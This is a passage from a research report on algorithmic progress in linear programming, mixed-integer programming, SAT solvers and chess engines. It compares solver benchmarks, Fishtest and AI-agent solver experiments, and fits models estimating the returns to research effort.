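The speedup of about 43,500 times from algorithms was therefore measured, at least for this model. The 82 years is an estimate, obtained by multiplying 29.8 days by 1,000 to allow for slower computers. Grötschel (2013) acknowledges in *Solving Linear Programs* that he took much of his material from Bixby and his slides.

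Grace thought the example was very likely chosen for its large speedup. Bixby's other results support her. The 43,500-fold speedup is 13 times his average for roughly the same period. Between 1997 and 2003, solving this model became 91 times faster, while at the pace measured on the 677 models it would have become about 3.5 times faster. Size probably explains part of the difference, since speedups in those years were greatest on large models. The 1988 version also used primal simplex, which is now rarely the fastest method. On the airline model, switching from primal to dual simplex alone made CPLEX 3.0 about 100 times faster.

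Sherry and Thompson, in *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, object to PCAST's broader conclusion because LP is only a case study and may not represent algorithms in general. In their survey of 125 types of algorithm, nearly half had improved little or not at all.

### Solvers from 2001 and 2020 on one machine

Koch and colleagues compared solvers from about 2001 with solvers from about 2020 on a desktop computer with an eight-core Intel i7 processor. The old group was CPLEX, Xpress and MOSEK, and the new group also included Gurobi and COPT. For each problem, they took the fastest time by any old solver and the fastest by any new one. One of the colleagues, Berthold, works for FICO, which sells Xpress.

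The comparison used 60 LP problems, mostly from Hans Mittelmann's public benchmarks, and excluded any that an old solver finished in under 10 seconds or a new one in under a second. The old and new solvers both solved 56 of the 60 within 24 hours, and on these the new solvers were about 9 times faster on average. For mixed-integer programming, both groups solved 105 of 339 problems, and the new solvers were about 50 times faster.

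The same old solver code ran about 20 times faster on the i7 than on an 870 MHz Pentium III, though the factor ranged from about 15 to more than 45 across problems. Multiplying the hardware and algorithmic gains gives a total speedup of 180 for LP and 1,000 for mixed-integer programming. For LP, hardware therefore contributed more than algorithms in these two decades, the reverse of Bixby's result for 1988 to 2004.

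The factor of 9 may still overstate the gain in algorithmic efficiency. The hardware tests used a single core, while the new solvers could use eight, so some of the benefit of extra cores counts as better software. The comparison also used the fastest of five new solvers but only three old ones. Koch and colleagues note that often no individual method in a given solver had become faster, but the fastest choice available had. They also think their selection of hard problems favours the new solvers.

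An average over problems that both old and new solvers can solve leaves out those that only new solvers can solve. One LP problem from 2008 had 29 million variables, and no solver could handle it at first. In 2009 CPLEX solved it in 139 days. A modern solver on a large server needs 16.5 hours. Much of the gain on such problems comes from 64-bit computing, which lets solvers use more than 4 GB of memory.

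### Why mixed-integer programming improved more

A mixed-integer solver normally begins by solving the problem without the whole-number rule. In the workshop with seven planks, this gives 2.5 stools and 1.5 tables, for a profit of 15. The solver can then split the problem in two:

1. With at most two stools, the best linear plan earns 14.33.
2. With at least three stools, the best plan is three stools and one table, which earns 14 and is already whole.
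3. Every whole-number plan earns a whole-number profit, so no plan with at most two stools can beat 14. The solver can stop.

This method is called branch and bound, and a hard problem can require millions of branches. A cutting plane can avoid some of them. Adding the two constraints, x + y ≤ 4 and x + 3y ≤ 7, and halving the result gives x + 2y ≤ 5.5. Since x and y are whole numbers, x + 2y can't exceed 5, so the solver can add x + 2y ≤ 5 as a constraint. The linear optimum is then three stools and one table, and the solver doesn't need to branch.

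Removing one branch also removes everything below it, so a better cutting plane or presolve step can save a lot of work. Koch and colleagues describe a problem that took an old solver on the Pentium III 28,354 branches and more than 32 hours. A new solver on the i7 needed one branch and 2.67 seconds. For another problem, the number of branches fell only from 467,454 to 192,719, and the solution was only 57 times faster, including the gain from hardware.

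In late 2007 Bixby re-ran twelve versions of CPLEX, released between 1991 and 2007, on 1,892 real mixed-integer problems, with a limit of 30,000 seconds per problem. He compared each version with the next and multiplied the average speedups, for a total speedup of more than 29,000 times. The largest gain, a factor of 10, came in 1998, when the CPLEX team systematically added ideas that theorists had developed over some thirty years. The next largest, a factor of 5.5, came in 1994 from the maturing of the dual simplex method, so part of the speedup in mixed-integer programming came from progress in LP.

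*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) presents a doubling of speed every 13 months as progress in linear programming, although the benchmark consists of mixed-integer problems.

The 29,000 also depends heavily on how Bixby combined the results. Koch and colleagues cite a study by Andrea Lodi that compared the 1991 and 2007 versions directly and found an average speedup of only 67.9. A small example shows how the two methods can disagree. Suppose there are three versions, two problems and a limit of 30,000 seconds:

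| Problem | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100 seconds | 1 second | 1 second |
| Hard | not solved | not solved | 300 seconds |

Bixby leaves out a problem if neither of the two versions being compared solves it, and otherwise counts an unsolved problem as taking 30,000 seconds. Suppose version 2 solves an easy problem 100 times faster than version 1, and version 3 is no faster on it than version 2. Suppose also that only version 3 solves a hard problem, in 300 seconds. From version 1 to 2, only the easy problem counts, so the speedup is 100. From version 2 to 3, the speedups are 1 and 100, with a geometric mean of 10. Multiplying the two steps gives 1,000, but comparing versions 1 and 3 directly gives 100 on both problems. The direct figure may be too low, because version 1 might have needed years for the hard problem, but neither problem has a measured speedup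 of 1,000.

Koch and colleagues show that time limits and penalties for unsolved problems can change a result just as much. On one set of mixed-integer problems, they get a speedup of 37 with a one-hour limit and 335 with a 24-hour limit. If each unsolved problem counts as ten times the 24-hour limit, the speedup rises to 1,647. Only the new solvers could finish 149 of the 240 problems in a standard collection, taking 104 seconds on average, and Koch and colleagues prefer to report these separately from the factor of 50.

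### Did LP run out of improvements?

The figures for LP suggest a steep slowdown:

| Period | Comparison | Speedup | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988–2004 | Primal simplex and the best of three later methods | 3,300 | 66% |
| 1997–2001 | Bixby's 677 models | 2.3 | 23% |
| 2001–2020 | Best solvers at each date | 9 | 12% |
| 2015–2022 | Simplex on large models | 3 | 17% |

Mixed-integer solvers kept improving while LP solvers barely improved. Bixby (2017), in *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming*, reports that Gurobi became 43 times faster on mixed-integer problems between version 1 in 2009 and version 7. This figure comes from the vendor, and the vendor's estimates have varied with the tests used. Bixby put the speedup from version 1 to version 5 at a factor of 16.2 in 2012, 12.8 in 2015 and 9.3 in 2017. Even the lowest of these is far more than LP solvers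 gained in the same years.

The companies that made the leading LP solvers also made the leading mixed-integer solvers, and they had good reasons to put their effort into mixed-integer solvers. *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (Bixby, 2015) reports a test of Gurobi on 3,550 mixed-integer problems. Gurobi solved 75% of them to proven optimality within 30,000 seconds, and slow LP was the obstacle in only 54 cases, about 1.5%. Most users already considered LP a solved problem, so making it twice as fast would have helped few of them.

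The field also draws on a small group of specialists. *Future perspectives of optimization* (Grötschel, 2014) lists developers from Grötschel's institute in Berlin who moved to CPLEX and Gurobi. One of them, Roland Wunderling, wrote an LP solver for his doctorate and then worked on LP for CPLEX. In 2013 he co-wrote a study of twelve years of progress in mixed-integer programming. This shows how easily people could move between LP and mixed-integer programming, though it doesn't show that he had stopped working on LP.

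There is also some evidence of exhaustion. Bixby repeatedly called for more research on LP, and some customers still needed it. One scheduling model took 18 hours to solve only the first linear problem. Faster LP also speeds up mixed-integer solvers, so companies still had some reason to work on it. Koch and colleagues found little theoretical progress in LP over twenty years. In mixed-integer programming, they found that each new idea helped a smaller share of problems, although every release still brought significant gains.

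No published record shows how the companies divided their developers' time, so the slowdown could reflect falling returns, falling effort or both. This uncertainty also limits any estimate of r for LP. But the claim that LP had nothing left to gain has proved wrong twice, first after the mid-1980s, when dual simplex and barrier methods became practical, and again after 2015, when simplex began to improve and a different kind of method became competitive.

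### First-order methods on graphics cards

According to Koch and colleagues, no leading LP solver used graphics processors (GPUs) as of 2020. GPUs work best when they can perform the same simple operation on many numbers at once. But simplex steps have to follow one another, and the sparse equations in barrier methods are hard to divide into equal pieces.

First-order methods suit GPUs much better. The best known is PDLP, which researchers at Google introduced in 2021. It adjusts a production plan and a set of prices in turn. In the workshop, hours and planks are free at first, so both products look profitable and the plan expands. When the plan needs more hours or planks than the workshop has, their prices rise, and production of a stool or table falls if its inputs cost more than it earns. The process settles at a price of 2 per hour and 1 per plank, with a plan of three stools and one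 table. At those prices, the inputs cost 3 for a stool and 5 for a table, exactly what each product earns.

Each step needs little more than multiplying the table of constraints by a list of numbers, and the method never solves a system of equations. It uses less memory than a barrier method, but it may take many thousands of steps, and reaching the last few digits of accuracy can take most of the running time.

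cuPDLP.jl brought this approach to GPUs in 2023, and others followed, including cuOpt from the chip maker NVIDIA. *On the Relationships among GPU-Accelerated First-Order Methods for Solving Linear Programming* (2025) compares several of them with Gurobi on large linear problems taken from mixed-integer models. The test required an accuracy of 10^−8, which is strict for a first-order method, and allowed 18,000 seconds. These six problems show the range of results (times in seconds):

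| Problem | cuPDLP.jl | cuOpt | HPR-LP | Gurobi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neos-2991472-kalu | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 91 |
| nucorsav | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 1,862 |
| neos-4332801-seret | over 18,000 | 9,260 | 301 | 419 |
| square47 | 572 | 154 | 548 | 57 |
| ivu06-big | 4,203 | 1,347 | 625 | 25 |
| dlr1 | over 18,000 | over 18,000 | 12,935 | 413 |

In the full comparison, cuOpt beat Gurobi on eight problems and lost on eight, and every solver failed on one more. cuOpt was hundreds of times faster than Gurobi on its best problems but more than 50 times slower on some others. A company that can run both and keep the first answer gains the most, as was also the case when barrier methods became available alongside simplex.

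Simplex also keeps an advantage when a solver needs an exact corner solution. Branch and bound solves long series of slightly different problems, and dual simplex can start each one from the corner where the previous one ended. A first-order method ends near the answer but usually not at a corner, so it needs crossover to reach one, and Bixby notes that crossover is hard to run in parallel.

Gurobi ran on an ordinary processor and the other solvers ran on GPUs, so these results don't come from equal hardware. Separating the effects of algorithms and hardware would take a design like Christiano's for chess, with first-order methods on ordinary processors and the best barrier code on a GPU. Comparing the GPU solvers with each other does isolate some algorithmic progress. HPR-LP, which is newer than cuPDLP.jl, was about 1.5 times faster on average on the 13 problems that both solved, and it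 solved three more. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) treats the growing use of GPUs as a sign that solvers are still improving. This growth is probably best seen as the kind of adaptation to new machines that Christiano described, since first-order methods became competitive only once suitable hardware was cheap.

Progress since 2020 is harder to check than earlier progress because several vendors have withdrawn from Mittelmann's benchmarks, which used to compare the main commercial solvers in public. The remaining evidence is mostly tests by developers of new solvers and figures from vendors.

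Gurobi advertises a 45-fold speedup in LP on fixed hardware. The figure covers only the 631 hardest problems in a collection of 2,648, and any problem a version can't solve in 10,000 seconds is counted as taking 100,000 seconds. A problem whose solving time falls from 10,100 seconds to 9,900 therefore counts as a tenfold improvement. Gurobi gives version 9.0 as the starting point, but the settings it lists begin with version 1, so the gain may cover more than a decade. Bixby's estimate of a threefold gain from about 2015 to 2022 is a safer guide to the speedup simplex users have seen, though it covers only large models.

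## What happened when effort rose sharply

The slowdown in linear programming after 2004 could reflect falling returns or falling effort. Periods when effort rose by a large factor within a few years are easier to interpret. If effort drives progress, progress should speed up soon after such a rise, though perhaps by a much smaller factor, as in the worked case for the law of motion.

### How Fishtest tests a change

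Until early 2013, one person, Marco Costalba, ran the test games for proposed changes to Stockfish. A contributor to the forum thread *Beta for Stockfish distributed testing* called this "a real bottleneck". Gary Linscott then wrote Fishtest, which spreads the games over volunteers' computers. Fishtest's documentation describes the process:

1. A developer submits a patch, which is a small change to Stockfish's code.
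2. The volunteers' computers download the current version, the patched version and a book of openings, and compile both versions.
3. Each computer plays a batch of games between the two and uploads the results.

The server then combines the results and applies a statistical test. The test needs many games because most patches change playing strength very little. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20130403-1714* records a patch by Joona Kiiski that won 2,278 games, lost 2,157 and drew 8,972. This is a gain of 3.14 Elo points with a margin of error of 3.4, so even after 13,407 games the patch might have made Stockfish slightly weaker. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of games, so reducing it to 1 point would take about 150,000 games.

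By 2015 Fishtest was using a sequential test, which stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The test compares two hypotheses, for example that a patch adds nothing and that it adds 3 points. If developers accept a 5% risk of each kind of error, testing continues until the results are about 19 times as likely under one hypothesis as under the other. Kiiski's results were only about 5 times as likely under a 3-point gain as under no gain, so this test would have continued. Bad patches usually fail early, which leaves more computer time for promising ones.

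Reliable tests also help developers remove code that adds nothing. Stockfish's release notes describe the testing framework as the big news of version 3. For version 4, the developers added 1,534 lines and deleted 1,703, and expected the shorter program to play better.

### How fast Stockfish improved

Linscott reported in *Beta for Stockfish distributed testing* that up to six computers played more than 400,000 games in the first weeks. By April 2015 the total was over 165 million games and 250 years of processor time, according to Wikipedia figures quoted by the blog Chess for All Ages (2015). That equals more than 100 processors running continuously for two years. If Costalba had been using four processors, testing had increased about thirtyfold. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, there were 1,130 testers by June 2018.

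A later page, *Stockfish Progression*, gives totals of 15,000 tests and 600 years of processor time. At that rate, someone with a single processor could have run about 25 tests a year.

Stockfish gained 120 Elo points in Fishtest's first 12 months. The forum thread *SF Progression since Fishtest inception* reports a similar pace, about 10 points a month, based on a tournament between 57 versions. Each version played 5,600 games, and the ratings had an error of 6 to 8 points. The December 2016 version won 2,947 of its games and lost 167.

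Tests between versions of the same engine exaggerate progress, though. Between Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13, the gain on the independent CCRL list was only 60% of the gain in the Stockfish team's own tests. At that ratio, 120 points a year becomes about 70, still roughly twice the pace of the leading engines on the CCRL list from 2006 to 2013. If a thirtyfold increase in testing doubled the pace, λ would be about 0.2. It would be higher if effort were measured by the number of people with ideas for patches, which probably grew much less than thirtyfold.

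The best engines overall show less sign of acceleration. SSDF's top rating rose only slightly faster from 2013 to 2016 than it had from 2001 to 2007. Stockfish may have been catching up with its rivals for part of this period.

Those rivals also make it harder to credit the volunteers with Stockfish's progress. Kai Laskos, a contributor to the tournament thread, pointed out that Komodo and Houdini had progressed almost as much, which he attributed to the spread of statistically sound testing tools. If Robert Houdart, working alone on Houdini, could nearly match Stockfish's progress, then good testing methods may have mattered more than the number of machines. But Houdini and Komodo were not independent of Stockfish, because their developers could read its code. *Stockfish Progression* says successful ideas from Fishtest had a definite effect on other engines.

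### Open-source engines

Sharing code lets more people work on an engine and saves them from solving the same problems again. Grace looked for a burst of progress from open-source chess engines because people in the field often said there had been one. Houdart, who wrote the engine Houdini, said for example that two decades earlier a programmer had to invent every part of an engine. He said that the open-source engine Stockfish inspired Houdini's use of several processors, and that many of Houdini's search and evaluation techniques came from IPPOLIT, which is also open source.

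Grace could not find the burst in the ratings up to 2013. The flat SSDF ratings after 2008 are partly due to SSDF's methods, but the top engines on the CCRL list also improved only at the usual pace.

Sharing may mostly help weaker engines catch up, as Rybka's rivals did after 2008. It may also have kept progress steady while improvements were becoming harder to find. The ratings can't rule this out, because nobody knows how fast engines would have improved without open source.

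The effect of sharing is clearer in SAT solvers. The competition requires entrants to publish their code and a description of their solver. Twelve of the 22 sequential solvers in Codel and colleagues' plot of the 2025 overall results have Kissat in their names. Copying an open-source solver does not guarantee catching up with its developers. When Kissat won in 2024, the Chair of Computer Architecture noted that the runners-up were far behind, although they were descended from earlier versions of Kissat.

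### AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero

In December 2017 Google's AI laboratory DeepMind announced AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, given only the rules. It used a large neural network to score positions and suggest moves. DeepMind generated the training games on 5,000 TPUs, Google's specialised AI chips, and training took nine hours.

AlphaZero won 28 of 100 games against Stockfish 8 and drew the rest. Critics objected that Stockfish had too little memory and had to spend exactly one minute on each move. In 2018, DeepMind published the results of a longer match played with tournament time limits. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839.

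The second result corresponds to a lead of about 52 Elo points. Stockfish's developers made a similar gain in little more than a year, between versions 8 and 9. The comparison is rough because draws compress Elo gaps in long games and the hardware differed. AlphaZero ran on four TPUs and examined about 60,000 positions a second, while Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores and examined about 60 million.

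In early 2018 Linscott, who wrote Fishtest, started Leela Chess Zero, an open-source project to reproduce AlphaZero. Volunteers generated its training games on their own graphics cards. In 2019 Leela beat Stockfish by 53.5 to 46.5 in the final of the Top Chess Engine Championship, so the method did not depend on DeepMind's hardware.

Stockfish kept alpha-beta search instead of adopting AlphaZero's search method, and added NNUE, a much smaller network than AlphaZero's. Leela's evaluations of positions later became important training data for Stockfish. Counts of Fishtest runs leave out the computing that produced those evaluations, so they understate the effort behind Stockfish's gains after 2020.

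### New teams in SAT and linear programming

Competition entries suggest that effort on SAT solvers has grown slowly. SAT-Race 2006's *Results* lists 16 solvers. The 2025 competition had 26 sequential and 8 parallel solvers, so entries roughly doubled in 19 years. This may overstate the growth, because teams often enter several versions of one solver. Counting everyone who publishes on SAT would include many people who never work on a competitive solver.

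The best-known change in linear programming came in 2008, when Zonghao Gu, Edward Rothberg and Robert Bixby, who had all worked on CPLEX, founded Gurobi. Gurobi's first three versions came out within a year. Grace notes that its mixed-integer solver improved less from the second version to the third than from the first to the second. This would be unsurprising for a new team that starts with methods its members already know.

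Progress in linear programming (LP) itself stayed slow after Gurobi's arrival, until about 2015. In the comparison by Koch and colleagues, the number of leading commercial solvers grew from three in 2001 to five in 2020. But a new company may work mostly on mixed-integer problems, so this count doesn't show how much more work went into LP.

Solvers improved rapidly on some linear programs when Google and NVIDIA later entered the field. But the new teams also used first-order methods and graphics processors, so the added effort may not explain all of the gains.

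### AI agents that improve solvers

Since 2025, several groups have used AI agents to write or rewrite solvers. These agents are large language models that edit code, run it and use the results to plan the next edit. The experiments are unusually informative about effort because some of the researchers recorded how many attempts they made and what those attempts cost.

*Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* describes SATLUTION, a system developed by Cunxi Yu and colleagues at NVIDIA. They gave it five solvers from the 2024 SAT competition and let it rewrite them over 70 cycles. In each cycle, one language model planned a change and another wrote the code. The new solver had to pass correctness checks before running on all 400 competition instances from 2024. The project used 90,000 hours of processor time and cost less than $20,000, of which $1,938 went to the language models.

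Yu and colleagues then tested the resulting solvers on the 2025 instances, which SATLUTION had not used. The three best solved 347, 345 and 344 of the 400. On the same machines, the 2025 winner solved 334 and the runner-up, Kissat, solved 331. If the researchers chose the three best after seeing these results, the figures slightly overstate the gain.

The SATLUTION paper describes the 2025 winners as human-designed, but the first-placed solver, AE-Kissat-MAB, was partly the work of a language model, according to *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (Green, Le Goues and Brown, 2026). Kissat is therefore the better human baseline. SATLUTION left 53 instances unsolved, about a quarter fewer than Kissat's 69. In the official results, AE-Kissat-MAB's advantage came from formulas that have a solution. It solved 173 of these, against 163 for Kissat, but was not among the top three on formulas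 without a solution.

SATLUTION still needed considerable help from people. Yu and colleagues wrote its rules and correctness checks, fixed errors that the agents couldn't, and later suggested broader strategies. In an early trial without the rules, 7 of 20 cycles failed and another 8 produced much worse solvers.

Green and colleagues instead had agents write a separate solver for each of 189 families of formulas, such as formulas about placing rooks on a chessboard. An agent could see 80% of the formulas in a family, and the researchers tested its solvers on the rest. The project produced more than 5,700 solvers and cost about $25,000 in model use. On average, a run took an hour and a half and cost $37.

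For each family, Green and colleagues compared their best specialist with the best of the four competition winners from 2023 to 2026. The specialists' scores were 12 times better on average, or 5 times better after adding the time needed to check the answers. These are ratios of PAR-2 scores with a 600-second limit, so they partly reflect the penalty for unsolved formulas, not just speed.

On one family the specialist's score was 323,000 times better, while on 68 of the 189 families it did not beat the best general solver. The agents recognised the original problem behind a formula and applied a known method that suited it, rather than inventing new algorithms. For example, a rook specialist can prove that a formula has no solution by counting the rooks it requires and finding more than the rows can hold.

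Most specialists don't accept formulas from other families, so the fivefold gain is weak evidence of progress in general-purpose solvers. Green and colleagues also tried specialists in five real software systems. With checking time included, the specialists beat the usual tools on new problems in only two systems, and in one of those the specialist could handle only half of the new problems.

An earlier version of the project also combined over a hundred specialist solvers into a general one. Green and colleagues report that this solver won the 2026 "SAT track", which appears to be the category for formulas with a solution. But the overall winner of the main track was still the combination of Satsuma and Kissat, according to SAtRes.

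Agents have also improved SMT solvers, which extend SAT solving to formulas with arithmetic and other kinds of data. In *Agent-Guided Configuration Tuning for SMT Solvers*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) let agents adjust the settings of an existing solver, cvc5. On problems not used for tuning, the tuned solver correctly solved 7.8% more problems from the 2026 competition and 6.8% more from 2025, averaged across categories. The time limit was only 24 seconds, so the gain may differ in longer runs.

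*Vibe-Coded and Tuned* (2026) goes further, describing a linear arithmetic solver written entirely by AI. The solver solved more problems than OpenSMT, which won that category in the 2026 competition. Its developers wanted to see how well agents could turn published research into code, so this too is partly a test of combining existing ideas.

There is less evidence for mixed-integer programming. *MILP-Evo* (2026) has a language model rewrite the parts of the open-source solver SCIP that choose cutting planes and branches. *Agentic MIP Research* (2026) uses agents to write and test add-ons for the same solver. The paper also reports that SCIP 10 solved only two more problems than SCIP 9 on a standard benchmark, which suggests how slow ordinary progress can be.

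### How far effort has varied

These are the largest changes in effort for which there are usable figures:

| Field | Measure of effort | Change | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Fishtest runs over eleven years | 10-fold | 1 |
| Chess | Processors testing Stockfish, before Fishtest and by 2015 | about 30-fold, if Costalba used four | 1.5 |
| SAT | Competition entries, 2006 to 2025 | 2-fold | 0.3 |
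| LP | Leading commercial solvers, 2001 to 2020 | 1.7-fold | 0.2 |
| SAT with agents | SATLUTION's cycles | 70-fold | 1.8 |
| SAT with agents | Average cost of the first and final specialist solvers | 3.5-fold | 0.5 |

Chess has the widest range among the human efforts. Multiplying the two chess rows gives only about a 300-fold increase, or 2.5 orders of magnitude, and even that probably overstates the total because the rows overlap in time. The SAT and LP figures are crude and could miss growth within teams. The agent figures measure accumulated work within a project, while the other rows compare effort at different dates.

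In most of these episodes, methods changed along with effort. Fishtest brought better statistics as well as more machines, and AlphaZero combined a new approach with enormous computing power. The experiments with agents come closer to separating the effect of effort from the effect of new ideas.

In *Discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models*, Sun, Ye and colleagues (2025) compared rewriting a simple solver's code with tuning its settings, allowing 50 attempts for each. Their system, AutoModSAT, had a language model rewrite parts of the solver, choosing from seven functions. A conventional tuning program could change only the settings. Across 11 sets of formulas, rewriting the code improved the PAR-2 score by over 40%, and the result was about 30% better than the tuned version.

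AutoModSAT also beat Kissat and CaDiCaL by about 30% on average, but having more possible changes to choose from didn't always help. On one set of formulas, the tuning program made Kissat far better than AutoModSAT, mostly by turning off two kinds of simplification. AutoModSAT couldn't turn them off because the switches were outside its seven functions. Its solvers also did poorly on kinds of formulas they had not been optimised for. Sun and colleagues report that an earlier system, AutoSAT, beat MiniSat on 12 of 19 sets of formulas but beat Kissat, a stronger solver, on only 4.

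Letting the agents work longer with the same method would isolate the effect of effort. SATLUTION improved quickly in its first 5 to 10 cycles by combining the strengths of its five starting solvers. Later gains were smaller, and it took about 50 cycles to overtake the 2025 winner on the 2024 instances. This looks like diminishing returns to effort, although the method also changed somewhat during the run. After cycle 33, the researchers began giving the agents PAR-2 scores as feedback, and they intervened more often in the later stages.

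The specialist solvers give a cleaner comparison over a smaller range. An agent's first solver cost $10.63 on average and scored 1.7 times better than the best general solver. By the end of a run, the average cost had risen to $37 and the solver scored 4.4 times better. Spending 3.5 times as much improved the score by a further factor of about 2.6. But Green and colleagues found that the family of formulas mattered much more than the amount spent. A cheap run could produce a huge gain if the family had a hidden structure that an agent could exploit, but more attempts helped little without one.

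## Estimates of the returns exponent from effort data

The experiments with AI agents varied effort over hours or weeks. To estimate the returns exponent, r, over years, researchers have to fit the law of motion to historical records of effort and efficiency. Erdil and colleagues did this and got central estimates of about 0.8 for Stockfish, 3.5 for SAT solvers and 1.1 for linear programming (LP). Only the Stockfish estimate uses a detailed history of both effort and efficiency. The other two each depend on a single figure for how fast solvers improved.

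### Fitting the law of motion to Stockfish

Erdil and colleagues estimated efficiency from the Elo gains that Stockfish's developers measure for successive versions, counting about 99 points as one doubling of computation. This gave them 255 data points, starting in 2013. They measured effort as the number of tests completed on Fishtest each day, averaged over the previous 30 days.

The law of motion by itself predicts a smooth curve, but Stockfish's record has many small ups and downs and one large jump in 2020, when the engine adopted NNUE. Erdil and colleagues therefore added random variation to the law.

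Their model treats progress as a series of random steps that are the same size on average. How quickly the steps come depends on effort and efficiency. With the exponents they estimated, doubling the number of tests makes the steps come 31% faster, because 2^0.392 is about 1.31. Doubling efficiency makes them come 28% slower, because ideas have become harder to find. As the steps add up, expected total progress grows faster than the random variation, so luck matters less in the long run.

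The size of each random step comes from a stable distribution. This family of probability distributions includes the bell curve, under which a jump like that of 2020 would be almost impossible, and others in which very large steps are rare but do happen. Erdil and colleagues estimated from the data how common large steps are. They allowed only upward jumps, which suits a project whose developers can reject any change that makes the engine worse.

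They then looked for the exponents that made the recorded history most probable. To estimate the uncertainty, they repeated the fit 100 times on resampled data (bootstrapping).

| Quantity | Best fit | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| λ, the response to current effort | 0.392 | 0.079 |
| β, how fast progress gets harder | 0.476 | 0.066 |
| r = λ/β | 0.825 | 0.15 |

If r is 0.825, doubling the number of tests would eventually multiply efficiency by about 1.8. The estimate is clearly above zero but only 1.2 standard errors below 1.

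The standard errors assume that the noise model is right. Erdil and colleagues considered several others. In one, the noise is independent for each unit of effort, so it tends to average out in weeks with more effort. In another, all work done at the same moment shares the same noise, so a week with more effort can go very well or very badly. They found that the choice of noise model can change the estimates of λ, β and r substantially. Even the model they chose does not explain 2020 well, since jumps of that size are uncommon in its simulated histories.

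### Does effort matter at all?

The estimate of r is useful only if the number of tests affects progress. To check this, Erdil and colleagues refitted the model with λ fixed at zero, so that efficiency grew regardless of effort. The full model fitted better, with a p-value of 0.004. If effort had no effect, an improvement at least this large would occur about four times in a thousand.

Erdil and colleagues also fitted both models to the first 80% of the data and compared their predictions for the rest. The model with effort did better by 2.79 units of log-likelihood, so it gave the later data about 16 times as much probability. They call this only a slight advantage. They chose the 80% mark so that the first part would include the arrival of NNUE. If NNUE had arrived in the second part, the comparison would mostly have tested which model happened to allow larger jumps.

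This evidence is better than what is available in most fields, but Erdil and colleagues warn that different controls or a different model could still overturn it.

### Why dividing growth rates gives 2.4

Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives r = 2.4, about three times the fitted value.

The division is valid only if efficiency is growing at its long-run pace. With r at 0.825 and tests growing by 23% a year, that pace would be about 19% a year. Stockfish improved almost three times as fast, so according to the fitted model it started far above that pace and has been slowing towards it. The ratings before NNUE show some slowing. Stockfish gained 120 Elo points in Fishtest's first year, but only about 58 a year between versions 7 and 11, although volunteers were contributing far more computing power by then.

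The fast start may also reflect a one-time gain from Fishtest, which introduced reliable statistical testing. The fitted model has no separate term for such a gain, so the slowdown afterwards would look like ideas getting harder to find. In that case, the estimate of β is too high and the true r is above 0.825.

Dividing growth rates works well when effort rises steadily and λ is large, because progress then depends mostly on recent effort. With λ at 0.39, progress still depends heavily on effort from earlier years, and a few recent years of heavy testing don't outweigh it. Erdil and colleagues suggest using accumulated effort instead of current effort when λ is known.

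### How r depends on the value of a doubling

The 0.825 figure also depends on the conversion from Elo to efficiency. The following check is original to this report.

If a doubling of computation is worth half as many Elo points as Erdil and colleagues assumed, the same Elo gain represents twice as many doublings of efficiency. Effort is unchanged, so each doubling of effort produced twice as many doublings of efficiency, and r is twice as high. In the law of motion, λ stays the same and β is halved. The noise model doesn't alter this result, because efficiency appears in that model only as A^β.

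The fitted r is therefore inversely proportional to the number of Elo points per doubling:

r = 0.825 × 99 / (Elo per doubling)

At 82 points per doubling, r is 1. If a doubling is worth less than that, r is above 1. The table applies the formula to measurements by Stockfish's developers:

| Measurement | Elo per doubling | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 80 seconds per player | 130 | 0.63 |
| Small speedups in one-minute games (used in the fit) | 99 | 0.825 |
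| 60 to 480 seconds per player | 73 | 1.12 |
| Stockfish 17 against 14, ten-second games | 64 | 1.3 |
| Stockfish 17 against 14, one-minute games | 41 | 2.0 |

The first and third rows come from giving an engine eight times as much time. The last two are Stockfish 17's lead divided by the number of doublings Stockfish 14 needed to equal it in the handicap matches. These two cover only three years of progress, so they can't replace the conversion for the whole period.

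The second and third rows matter most because both start from one-minute games. The 99 comes from a rule in *Useful data* that a 1% speedup adds 1.43 Elo points. The page recommends this rule only for speedups below about 5%, but Erdil and colleagues applied it to a total gain of several hundred points. When the developers gave Stockfish eight times as much time, each doubling added only 73 points on average. Two measurements from the same page therefore give one estimate of r above 1 and one below.

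Tests of other engines are inconclusive. The forum thread *Elo points gain from doubling time* reports that doubling Komodo's time added about 90 Elo points in fast games and 70 in slower ones. A formula fitted to these results predicts 46 at tournament speed. These figures would give r = 0.9, 1.2 and 1.8. In *Elo versus speed*, Osterlund mentions an old rule of 50 to 70 points per doubling, which would put r between 1.2 and 1.6. But when he rewrote his own engine in a faster programming language, roughly doubling its speed, it seemed to gain much more than that, which would point to a lower r.

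None of these figures can be applied directly to Stockfish's ratings, because the ratings and the conversion have to come from the same kind of game.

Two further errors bias r in opposite directions. The value of a doubling has fallen as Stockfish improved, so a fixed conversion understates recent efficiency gains. This makes progress seem to slow down more than it did, which raises β and lowers r. The second error is that matches between versions of one engine exaggerate progress. If only the ratings were exaggerated, by as much as the comparison with the CCRL list suggests, correcting them would lower r to about 0.5. But the developers also measured the value of speedups by playing Stockfish against itself, so the two exaggerations probably cancel in part.

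Stockfish's r is therefore probably near 1, but the data are not enough to determine whether it is above or below. The standard error of 0.15 leaves out the uncertainty about the conversion, which is at least as large.

### Estimating r from one data point

For SAT and LP, Erdil and colleagues had only one growth rate for efficiency in each field. The law of motion has three unknown numbers (λ, β and θ) even without noise, so one growth rate can't determine them. The researchers therefore used Bayesian inference, which starts from a broad range of plausible values and narrows it with the available data.

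For effort, they counted the distinct authors of papers that the research database OpenAlex files under "boolean satisfiability problem" or "linear programming". The method then works as follows:

1. Choose starting distributions, called priors, for λ and β. Each has a median of 1 and puts 90% of its probability between 0.08 and 12.7. The resulting prior for r also has a median of 1, and its 90% interval runs from 0.027 to 37.5.
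2. For each combination of values, calculate how probable the observed improvement would be, given the growth in authors.
3. Give more weight to the combinations that make the observed improvement more probable.
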